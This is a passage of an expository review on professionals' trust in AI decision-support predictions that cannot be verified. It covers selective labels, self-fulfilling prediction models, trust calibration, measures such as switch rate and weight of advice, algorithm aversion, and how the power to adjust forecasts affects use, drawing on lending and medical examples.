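# Professionals' trust in AI predictions they cannot fully verify

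## Predictions that cannot be checked, and what trusting them means

A decision-support tool is a computer system that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who remains responsible for the decision. In credit scoring, for example, a baker might ask his bank for a loan to open a second shop. His accounts are in order, he has never missed a payment, and the loan officer who interviews him would be happy to lend. The bank's system, which estimates the chance of default from the records of past borrowers, rates him as high-risk and recommends refusal. The officer may know something that is missing from the system's data, such as that last year's dip in sales came from roadworks outside the shop. The estimate may equally reflect a pattern across thousands of loans that no single officer could have noticed. She has to decide that afternoon, and she can't tell from the information on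 her screen whether her judgment or the system's estimate is right.

She will also have to explain her decision to the baker if she refuses the loan, or to her manager if she lends and the loan goes bad. Both are third parties, meaning people, other than the user, who are affected by the decision or may demand an explanation for it.

Judges, doctors, recruiters and social workers are in a similar position, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use risk-assessment tools to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Vendors' accuracy figures are of limited help to these users because developers usually build a system using data from a different population than the one it serves. When outside researchers tested a widely used hospital model for detecting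 sepsis, a life-threatening condition, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

The user also cannot simply check how the system reached its prediction. In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, an article for the research laboratory of the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) points out that a numerical score is especially hard to contest, because to propose a better one the user would usually have to redo the inference that produced it. A user who cannot do that relies on intuition, or on a habit of believing or doubting the machine.

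### Why a prediction may resist checking

The most obvious obstacle to checking a prediction is delay. A business loan runs for years, and the default that would confirm the system's warning may not come until the fourth, after the loan officer has decided hundreds of other cases. Medicine has the same problem. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), a study of a major US hospital's radiology department as it tried out AI tools, a manager said it takes at least a year to find out whether a breast scan read as clear was a missed cancer. Sometimes nobody finds out whether a diagnosis was right, because a patient who never comes back may have recovered because it was right, recovered although it was wrong, or got worse and gone elsewhere.

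In lending, the decision itself determines whether an outcome can be observed. If the officer refuses the baker a loan, nobody learns whether he would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes its counterpart in the courts, where re-arrest before trial can be observed only among defendants whom a judge has released. When the system recommends a bad loan, the default is recorded under the officer's name, but when she turns away a good borrower on its advice, there is no record of the mistake. An officer who follows every recommendation to refuse therefore gets no evidence of mistaken refusals when deciding how much to trust the system.

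The same gap affects the data developers use to build the system. Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant defaults, X be the recorded facts about the applicant, and D = 1 mean that an officer decided to lend. The bank wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of default for anyone with those facts. Its records hold outcomes only for people who got a loan, so a model fitted to them estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of default among applicants with those facts whom an officer approved. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this difference, which matters whenever officers acted on unrecorded information. For example, if officers lent to applicants with thin accounts only when the interview went very well, those borrowers may have repaid reliably. The model will then rate applicants with thin accounts as safe even if they would have failed the interview.

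This problem has partial solutions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the differences between officers. An applicant whom a strict officer refused may resemble one whom a lenient colleague approved, so the approved applicant's repayments give some information about the refused one. This helps the people who build and test the model, but it does not tell the officer whether this baker would have repaid.

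Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome it predicted. Liu and colleagues contrast a person deciding whether to take an umbrella with a physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain, so the person can check the forecast against the weather. The physician prescribes the drug to change what happens, and once she has chosen, nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared under the other choice. If a tool warns of a heart attack, the doctor gives preventive treatment and no heart attack follows, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the warning was wrong or the treatment worked.

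A prediction model can even harm patients while appearing to succeed, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, shows. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from tumour growth. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients who would benefit more.

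In an invented example, the two groups are of equal size, and 60% of the slow-tumour patients and 40% of the fast-tumour patients lived for six months when everyone received radiotherapy. Under the new rule, the slow group stays at 60% and the fast group, now untreated, falls to 20%. Such models are commonly measured by the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, so the hospital's monitoring would show an improved model even though patients died earlier because of it. Measured accuracy can also fall when a model helps patients. If doctors treat the patients it marks as high-risk and the treatment works, fewer of the bad outcomes it predicted occur.

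Even a full set of outcomes would not show whether predictions were right where people disagree about what the right answer is. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish what professionals care about, such as creditworthiness or job performance, from the recorded stand-in that a model predicts, such as loan default or a supervisor's review. A careful borrower may default after an accident. In hiring, someone has to judge which past candidates were good. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* explains that the training data may label each candidate as good or not good, and that developers then treat those labels as "ground truth", the standard against which they measure accuracy.

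The hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied had this problem with all five tools it tested. Over eleven months in 2019, the researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and interviewed managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists. Each tool had an impressive published accuracy, usually reported as an AUC. The hospital then ran pilot studies on its own cases, judging the tools mainly against its own experts' readings, and every tool performed worse than expected.

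| Tool's task | Accuracy its developers reported | What counted as correct in the hospital's pilot | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours on MRI | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three tumour regions | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist | Further exploration |
| Estimating a child's bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Further exploration |
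| Finding cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist's diagnosis | Future unclear |
| Classifying lesions on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist's diagnosis, with tissue results or follow-up for some cases | Future unclear |
| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85 to 0.97 across 14 disease categories | Consensus of two chest radiologists | Further exploration |

Some errors were obvious, as when the tumour software included half the scalp in an outline. In other disagreements it was harder to tell whether the software or the expert was wrong, and the managers began to examine the experts' labels. Radiologists often differ over a child's bone age, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. Tumour outlines also differ depending on which of several accepted methods is used to draw the border. The managers also learned that the experts who labelled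 cases for the mammogram tool had worked without the patients' earlier images, which radiologists would regard as malpractice in ordinary work. "The standard we use is the radiologists' read, but is the radiologist right?" one manager asked, and said they did not know.

The study relied on observation and interviews in one department, so it cannot show how common such disputes are elsewhere. It does show that a figure like the bone-age tool's 0.989 measures agreement, to within twelve months, with the average opinion of three radiologists.

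### Trust, reliance and calibration

The hospital adopted three of the tools although it still had no clear measure of their accuracy. For brain tumours, the managers thought the existing method was so poor that almost anything would improve on it. With the chest tool, a mistake would put a patient in the wrong place in the queue, but a doctor would still read the image. In each case the managers weighed how badly they would be hurt if the tool was wrong, and this exposure to harm is central to how researchers define trust.

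The most widely used definition of trust comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. The last condition makes the definition fit predictions that are hard to check. However, Mayer and colleagues were writing about people in organisations, and they limited their definition to a party that others perceive as acting with a will of its own, which does not describe a credit score well.

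Lee and See (2004) dropped that condition in *Trust in automation*, a review that covers pilots, ship's crews and factory operators. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the system lead to an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Mayer's "willingness" comes slightly later in this sequence than Lee and See's "attitude", but both come before behaviour. For a decision-support tool, then, trust is the willingness to depend on the system while exposed to harm if it is wrong, and reliance is the behaviour, measured by how far a decision follows the system's output.

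Trust and reliance often occur without each other. If the bank requires officers to justify in writing any departure from the recommendation, the loan officer may refuse the baker even though she thinks the score is nonsense. Mayer and colleagues make the same point about coworkers who cooperate because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. They appear to trust each other but may not. Conversely, Lee and See note that operators who trust an automatic system may leave it off because they have no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

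The right amount of trust depends on the system. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Overtrust tends to produce overreliance, which means following the system when it is wrong and one's own judgement or evidence would have been better.

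A single correct level of trust is still not enough, because fully calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's accuracy across different kinds of cases. Suppose the bank's system predicts well for salaried employees and badly for seasonal businesses. An officer who trusts it moderately for everyone may be about right on average, but she will overrule it too often for the employees and too seldom for the businesses. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity" for how far it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole.

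A rise in trust is not in itself an improvement. A smoother interface or an enthusiastic training day may make officers more willing to follow a system's score without changing any of its predictions. Decisions will probably get better if the officers had been ignoring a good system, but officers who were already following a poor one will make more of its mistakes. Research reports can obscure this difference because, as Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a property of a system and for a user's impression of it. A study can therefore report that users found a system more trustworthy when only their impression has changed.

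### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Researchers can measure trust in a system directly by asking users to rate their agreement with statements about it. These questionnaires capture users' attitudes fairly well but are a poor guide to their decisions. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, cite earlier experiments in which such self-reports failed to predict how well people performed when making decisions with a system's help.

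One measure of behaviour is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the system's recommendation. It is easy to calculate from a bank's or hospital's records, but people often agree with a system that did not influence them. If a loan officer and the system would independently reach the same verdict on 80 applications out of 100, an agreement rate of 85% reflects a net shift of only five cases.

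To separate influence from coincidence, experimenters ask for the decision twice, before and after the person sees the recommendation. The switch rate is then the share of disagreements in which the person gives up the first answer for the system's. For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, which psychologists developed for advice between people. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes the procedure: a person, called the judge, makes a first estimate, receives advice, and makes a final one. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), the most common measure of how much the advice counted is

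weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the officer values the baker's premises, which would secure the loan, at €200,000. After seeing the system's valuation of €240,000, she revises her estimate to €210,000. Her weight of advice is (210,000 − 200,000) / (240,000 − 200,000) = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way towards the system's valuation. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, because the denominator is then zero.

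Researchers can calculate the switch rate and the weight of advice without knowing the right answer. This makes both measures convenient where the answer is missing, but neither can show whether the reliance was wise. The officer's weight of advice is 0.25 whether the premises later sell for €240,000, in which case she should have moved further, or for €195,000, in which case she should not have moved up at all.

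Spillner and colleagues asked people recruited online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, using records from Portugal with known outcomes. Each participant judged 15 students, answering once alone and again after seeing an AI suggestion, which in some conditions came with reasons. The researchers held the AI's accuracy at 73% and never told participants whether their answers were right. Across the 283 people in the analysis, the switch rate was 42.9%.

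With only two possible answers, exactly one party was right in every disagreement, so the researchers could separate switches that corrected a mistake from those that replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one, which is overreliance. Participants switched in 48% of the disagreements when the AI was right and in 34% when it was wrong. Switching at random in 43% of disagreements would have produced almost the same overall rate without any ability to tell good suggestions from bad. The 14-point gap shows that participants had some of this ability, but not a great deal, since they still kept a wrong answer in about half the cases where the AI was right and gave up a correct one in a third of the cases where it was wrong.

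Their accuracy still rose, from 65.5% alone to 72.3% with the AI. They would have done roughly as well by copying the AI every time, so on average their own judgement added nothing. Overreliance and better decisions can occur together when the AI is more accurate than its user, so a full assessment needs both the divided switch rate and the accuracy of the final decisions.

The participants were not professionals responsible for real decisions, and half of the final answers took under six seconds. The task also differed from a loan officer's because the participants' answers could not affect the outcome. The Portuguese students had already graduated or dropped out, so every switch could be scored. Guerdan and colleagues note that laboratory studies often use such tasks, which partly differ from the settings where organisations deploy these tools. A bank cannot score every switch its officers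 make, because when an officer who meant to lend follows a recommendation to refuse, there is no loan and therefore no outcome to score.

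## How trust forms when outcomes stay hidden

The loan officer cannot check most of the system's predictions, so she has to judge it on other evidence. She may know how it scored in the bank's tests. She will hear about some of the loans that went bad and notice how often the system agrees with her. Her colleagues have opinions about it, and the bank has approved it. All of this is evidence about the system's accuracy, but it is often weaker than it seems.

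### The test record

A test on several thousand past loans covers more cases than one officer will see resolved in years. Reported accuracy also affects users' trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which both the accuracy users read about and the accuracy they observed affected their trust more than the model's stated confidence in its predictions did.

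A test record gives an average, however, and the officer decides about one applicant at a time. If a system is right about 95% of salaried employees and 60% of seasonal businesses, and one applicant in seven runs a seasonal business, the bank can truthfully report 90% accuracy. That figure also holds only if the bank's applicants resemble those in the test and the answers used to score the test were correct.

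### Learning from the outcomes that become known

The officer could keep her own tally. Suppose the vendor promises 90% accuracy, and she would stop relying on the system if the true figure were only 80%. By the usual statistical standard, she wants no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference from 80% when there is none (in either direction), and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the system really is 90% accurate. The number of resolved cases she needs is

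n = [1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 107,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to those two standards. If she learns the outcome of one case in ten, she needs about 1,070 cases. At five applications a day, that is some ten months of work, and she must then wait for the loans to run their course.

A professional can learn little about a system's accuracy from only ten cases with known outcomes. A system with 80% accuracy has a 38% chance of getting at least nine right, and a system with 90% accuracy has a 26% chance of getting two or more wrong.

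Even 107 outcomes are enough only if they are a fair sample of all the cases, and in lending they are not. She never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. Among those she approved, she learns of defaults before she learns of full repayments. Suppose the system rates 100 borrowers as safe for a five-year loan, and 90 of them will repay. Most of the other ten may default within three years, before any of the 90 has finished repaying, so every final outcome she knows of at that point is a mistake by the system.

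### What a visible mistake does to trust

A system with 90% accuracy has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten resolved cases, so the officer will probably see it fail long before she can estimate how often it fails. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave that name to the habit of avoiding an algorithm that is more accurate than the alternative, and traced the habit to seeing the algorithm err.

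In three of their five studies, visitors to a university laboratory played the part of business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast each applicant's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. In the main version, some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some saw how their own forecasts had turned out, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. In one study, they chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

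The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error in the admissions task and 90–97% more in a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers. Even so, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% had seen the model outperform the human forecasts. In three of the four studies that compared the groups, aversion to the model was statistically significant even among these participants.

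Lower confidence in the model appears to be the cause. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing human forecasts fail did not consistently lower confidence in humans, although the humans' errors were larger than the model's.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the model missed an applicant's true rank by about 23 percentiles on average. But switching to a human forecaster was a mistake, because the human forecasts missed by about 27. The participants were mostly students and online workers, and they had no facts that the model lacked. A loan officer who knows about the roadworks outside the baker's shop may have a better reason to prefer her own judgment.

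Later findings are mixed. Ahn and colleagues asked 1,511 people recruited online to estimate the chance that two people who met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made an initial estimate, saw the prediction of a model with about 79% accuracy, and revised their answer. Some then learned what the couple had decided, which the researchers call outcome feedback. Some also saw a chart of the factors that mattered most to the model, either in general or for that couple.

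Outcome feedback increased the weight participants gave the model's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, even though it exposed the model's mistakes. The charts had a smaller, unreliable effect. But decisions improved less than trust did. With feedback, the error in participants' final estimates fell by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment, and the change in the second was too small to distinguish from chance.

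One reason is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. The share of answers that went further than the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives the example of a user who starts at 25%, sees the AI predict 50%, and moves to 75%. The share of answers that moved away from the AI's prediction also rose, from 3% to 7%. When participants had followed the AI and then found that their first answer had been better, they trusted the AI less in later cases and often went against it.

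A single failure can lower trust, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, while a run of mostly good results raises it. The two studies' results may differ partly because Dietvorst and colleagues made people commit to one forecaster for the whole round, whereas Ahn and colleagues let them move partway towards the AI's prediction each time. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

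Professionals can also trust AI too much. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence. In one of the experiments, the treatment had no effect.

In the speed-dating study, participants who received feedback learned the outcome of each case immediately after their final estimate. Loan officers and doctors rarely learn outcomes that quickly, so they usually lack the kind of evidence that raised trust most in the study.

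### Agreement with the user's own judgment

When people have little feedback about a model's performance, they tend to judge it by how often it agrees with them, according to earlier work that Ahn and colleagues cite. People can see agreement immediately in every case, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. The following comparison assumes that the loan officer is right about 80% of applicants and that three systems each give a yes-or-no verdict.

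| System | Accuracy | How often it agrees with her | Chance that both are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes unrelated to hers | 90% | 74% | 97% |
| Makes mistakes unrelated to hers | 80% | 68% | 94% |
| Reproduces her own judgment exactly | 80% | 100% | 80% |

If a system's mistakes are unrelated to a professional's, she can be more confident in a judgment when the system agrees with it. A more accurate system will agree with her more often, and its agreement should raise her confidence more. But a system that repeats all her mistakes will agree with her most often, and its agreement should not raise her confidence at all. She cannot tell which kind of system she has by counting agreements, and developers often build systems from the past decisions of people like her.

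The psychologists in a Danish case study were in this position. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj et al., 2025) describes interviews with five of the nine people who screen patients for an online therapy clinic. Each tried a tool that uses patients' questionnaire answers to predict which of four treatments they need, such as treatment for depression or for panic disorder. The developers had trained it on 1,068 past patients, using the treatment the clinic's own psychologists had chosen for each patient as the "correct" answer.

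One of the main reasons the psychologists trusted the tool was that it agreed with them. One said that everything it produced fitted their clinical judgment. Another trusted it more after finding that it agreed with them, but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Once the psychologists trusted the tool, they paused when it disagreed with them and compared its reasons with their own, but they did not stop trusting it.

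They also liked how the tool presented its predictions. It explained them with the questionnaire scores they used every day, and it drew each probability as a shape that grew wider when the prediction was less certain. These features helped them understand the predictions, but a less accurate tool could use the same familiar scores.

The psychologists had better evidence for one of the four invented patients, because they could check the tool's reason against his record. His total scores were low, and they found him hard to assess. The tool suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to a question on which he had reported having a phobia. Several of the psychologists had overlooked that answer.

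Their trust remained conditional. They had not seen any figures on the tool's accuracy and wanted them before using it in practice. They also objected that it could not read what patients had written in their own words. They were willing to let it send clear cases on to an interview with a psychologist, but not to let it turn anyone away.

### Disagreement without reasons

When an AI tool disagrees with a professional, the professional has to decide which of them is wrong. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) followed 40 radiologists at a US teaching hospital over ten months and observed more than 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used AI tools: one to find signs of lung cancer on CT scans, one to find breast cancer on mammograms, and one to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays. The radiologists formed their own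 opinion before looking at the tool's result, which came without an explanation.

When the AI tool's result matched their own opinion, the radiologists felt more certain. A lung specialist who had found no nodules, the small spots that may be cancer, felt "very comfortable" once the tool had found none either. In most cases, though, the two differed. The radiologists could not tell what the tool had responded to, and in all three departments they became less certain than before. The tool might, for example, mark only one of two identical-looking specks on a mammogram. A paediatric radiologist who often disagreed with the bone-age tool wondered whether she knew how to read bone ages.

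Only the lung specialists regularly used the results in their final diagnoses. When the tool marked a spot they had not flagged, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier images. In one case, a radiologist examined three such spots, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The tool gave no explanation for its results, but he could investigate them with evidence of his own.

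The breast specialists usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them. They each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case, and in their experience the tool flagged a lot of harmless tissue. The bone-age specialists had more confidence in their own method and less material to investigate. Their tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", while they compared a single X-ray with a textbook that had one standard image per year of age. Looking at the X-ray and the textbook image again rarely changed their minds.

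Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference may be explained by time pressure, the richness of the images, and whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty. Three departments are too few to separate these causes. All three tools had good published results, so those results alone did not determine how the radiologists used them.

The study also does not show which department was right. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back about an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged it benign after new images were taken. If the first radiologist had followed the tool, the patient might have avoided the extra tests. But without long-term follow-up, nobody could say whether the colleague was correct.

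### The word of colleagues and institutions

Professionals can also rely on others who are better able to check. A regulator or a large hospital can pool outcomes from many users and reach 107 resolved cases long before any single user could. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 40 studies, lists several findings of this kind. Ear, nose and throat doctors wanted a trustworthy AI to agree with both expert analysis and their own judgment. In a Swedish study of a melanoma tool for primary care, the factors in trust included certification and a recommendation from dermatologists.

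Such endorsements are only as reliable as the checks behind them. If ten colleagues recommend a system because it usually agrees with them, the officer has the same weak evidence ten times over. An institution's approval may mean that someone measured the system's accuracy on local cases, or only that someone read the vendor's figures.

### The same accuracy from an unfamiliar source

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested how professionals respond when they have both an accuracy figure and an official approval. They surveyed 372 primary care physicians, from about a fifth of Denmark's primary care clinics, about invented patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. A laboratory culture takes two to four days to confirm an infection, so doctors usually have to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics before they have the result.

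Each physician estimated the probability of infection for six patients, before and after seeing a test result. Some physicians saw the result of a dipstick, a familiar strip test of the patient's urine. The others saw the result of a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical history as well as the dipstick result, and the researchers asked them to assume that the tool had clinical approval. The researchers gave both tests a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so each would be positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones.

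A positive result is twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (80% against 40%), and a negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%). A doctor who puts the chance of infection at 50% before testing should therefore raise it to 67% after a positive result and lower it to 25% after a negative one, whichever test produced the result.

On average, the dipstick moved the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points and the AI tool moved them by about 11, which is 41% less. Much of the gap came from physicians who largely ignored the tool. In the AI group, 34.1% of physicians changed their estimates by less than three points for most of their patients, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group.

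The remaining physicians responded to a positive AI result as strongly as to a positive dipstick, but gave too little weight to a negative AI result. Huang and colleagues think this is because doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick helps rule out infection, but have no such rule for the AI tool. Across the whole AI group, physicians who saw a negative result were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription than physicians who saw a negative dipstick.

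The physicians who ignored the tool were similar to those who used it in age and quality of prescribing, although their clinics held more consultations by phone and fewer by email or video. When asked what they had considered, they more often expressed general distrust of the tool or complained that they could not see how it worked. Those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on.

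The dipstick was familiar and the AI tool was new, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap was due to AI and how much to novelty. Caution about a new tool may be sensible in practice, because tools are often less accurate in a new clinic than stated. But the physicians in the experiment had no reason to think the dipstick was better. Both tests had the same stated accuracy, and before seeing the researchers' figures, the physicians had estimated the dipstick's accuracy at slightly below that level.

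In a second part of the experiment, physicians saw a dipstick result and an AI result together, and the two always matched. The researchers told one group that the AI tool had not used the dipstick result, so the match was additional evidence. They told the other group, with a reminder on every screen, that the tool had already used the dipstick result, so the match added little or nothing. The second group should have changed their estimates by about 7 percentage points less than the first, but the two groups changed theirs by almost the same amount. Physicians were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics when they saw a positive dipstick result with a positive AI result than when they saw an equally informative AI result alone.

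## How the power to adjust a prediction affects willingness to use it

About a third of the Danish physicians who saw the AI tool's results largely ignored them, although they knew its stated accuracy. As a possible remedy, researchers have tested letting users change a system's predictions or influence how developers build it. Whether this improves decisions depends on how users exercise that power.

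### Kinds of control

The bank could give its loan officer several kinds of control over the system.

| Control | What the loan officer could do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded adjustment | Move each estimate up or down by at most 5 percentage points | Outcome control |
| Limited number of overrides | Replace the system's estimate with her own for up to 10 applicants in every 20 | Outcome control |
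| Free editing | See the estimate and enter any figure she likes | Outcome control |
| Choice of inputs or training method | Help decide which facts the system uses, or which statistical method produces it | Process control |
| Correction of training data | Remove faulty records or irrelevant variables before developers retrain the system | Process control |

The last column follows the distinction between outcome control and process control in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023). Outcome control is the power to adjust or reject the system's output, and process control is the power to influence how developers build the system.

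The officer knows about the roadworks outside the baker's shop, but the system does not. Facts about a case that only the professional knows are called private information. Outcome control lets her use this information to lower the baker's estimated risk without changing anyone else's. Process control changes the predictions for all applicants. She might persuade the developers to add local business conditions to the inputs, but that would not correct the baker's estimate this afternoon.

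### Choosing between a model and one's own judgment

Most of the later experiments build on *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, in which Dietvorst and colleagues tested three forms of outcome control. In their first study, 288 people with an average age of 22 forecast in a university laboratory how 20 real high school students had ranked on a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. They also learned that analysts had built a statistical model from the records of thousands of students, using only the same nine facts. They were told that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5.

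The researchers then assigned participants at random to four groups. People in three of the groups had to choose, once and before making any forecasts, whether to use the model or rely entirely on themselves. The groups differed in what happened to those who chose the model:

- One group had to accept all its forecasts unchanged.
- One group could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.
- One group could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with any figure.

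The fourth group had no choice to make. They saw the model's forecast for every student and could enter whatever figure they liked.

Only 32% of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could replace ten forecasts.

Participants adjusted the model's forecasts sparingly. Those with the 10-percentile limit moved them by 4.71 percentiles on average. Those who could override ten forecasts moved them by 5.29, averaged over all 20 students, and those who could edit freely moved them by 8.18. People in the no-change group, who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's, differed from the model by 18.66 percentiles.

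All three groups with some control made smaller errors than the no-change group. People in the no-change group were no worse at forecasting, but fewer of them used the model. Free editing also reduced errors, probably because people who saw the model's figure first stayed fairly close to it. Nobody in the free-editing group had an average error above 28 percentiles.

The type of control participants had over the model's forecasts affected their accuracy more than their willingness to use the model. In an earlier version of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues describe a second task, in which 1,040 online workers ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. The model's forecasts were off by 4.3 ranks on average. When participants could not change the forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. That rose to 75% when they could adjust each forecast by up to five ranks, and 77% when they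 could replace ten of the 20. But the group that could replace ten forecasts was no more accurate than the group that could change none. Those in the ten-forecast group who used the model changed its forecasts by an average of 4.17 ranks across the ten they were allowed to change, almost as much as its typical error. Limiting the size of each change therefore seems safer than limiting the number of changes, at least when users have no information that the model lacks.

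### How much control people need

The 10-percentile limit left participants a lot of room to adjust, so Dietvorst and colleagues also tried tighter ones. In the second published study, 816 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, forecast the same maths results. When participants could not adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. When they could, 71% chose it with a limit of 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. The differences between the three limits were small enough to be due to chance. Participants who could adjust by up to 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average.

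These participants chose before they had used the model. In real work, people have to keep using a system after it has made mistakes, and people in the 2015 experiments became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing its errors. A third study, with 818 Mechanical Turk workers, therefore had two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, the researchers assigned half the participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter to edit them freely. Participants rated their method and then learned their average error. For the second round, they chose between using the model's forecasts unchanged, making their own, and adjusting the model's.

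People who could change the model's forecasts were more satisfied with their method than people who could not, and those whose changes were limited were as satisfied as those whose changes were not. After learning about their errors, more than 80% of participants in every group still chose to use the model in some way. Surprisingly, people who had been able to change its forecasts were more willing to use it unchanged. In the second round, 30% of them chose to do so, compared with 12% of those who had already used it that way.

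Being able to change the model also seemed to protect people's confidence after errors. According to the earlier version of the paper, only the participants who could not change the model became significantly less satisfied and less confident after learning their results, even though their errors were, if anything, smaller. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the effect on choice, because participants read about two alternative methods just before the second ratings. The published version moves these ratings to a supplement because that comparison may have caused the change. The gap between 30% and 12% may also have another cause, since people who used the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so never found out how hard the task was.

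### Adding an explanation

In these experiments, participants knew which facts the model used but not how it combined them. If people want control because they cannot tell what a model is doing, an explanation might make control unnecessary. An explanation might also make control more useful by showing people which predictions need changing. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities with 280 people recruited online.

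The participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, using the time, the type of day and four facts about the weather. The researchers told them that average demand was 190 bicycles an hour and that the model's average error was about 80. One group could only accept or reject the model as a whole, one could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, and one could edit the predictions freely. In each group, about half the participants also saw how the model worked.

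The model was simple enough to show in full. It added up separate contributions from the six facts:

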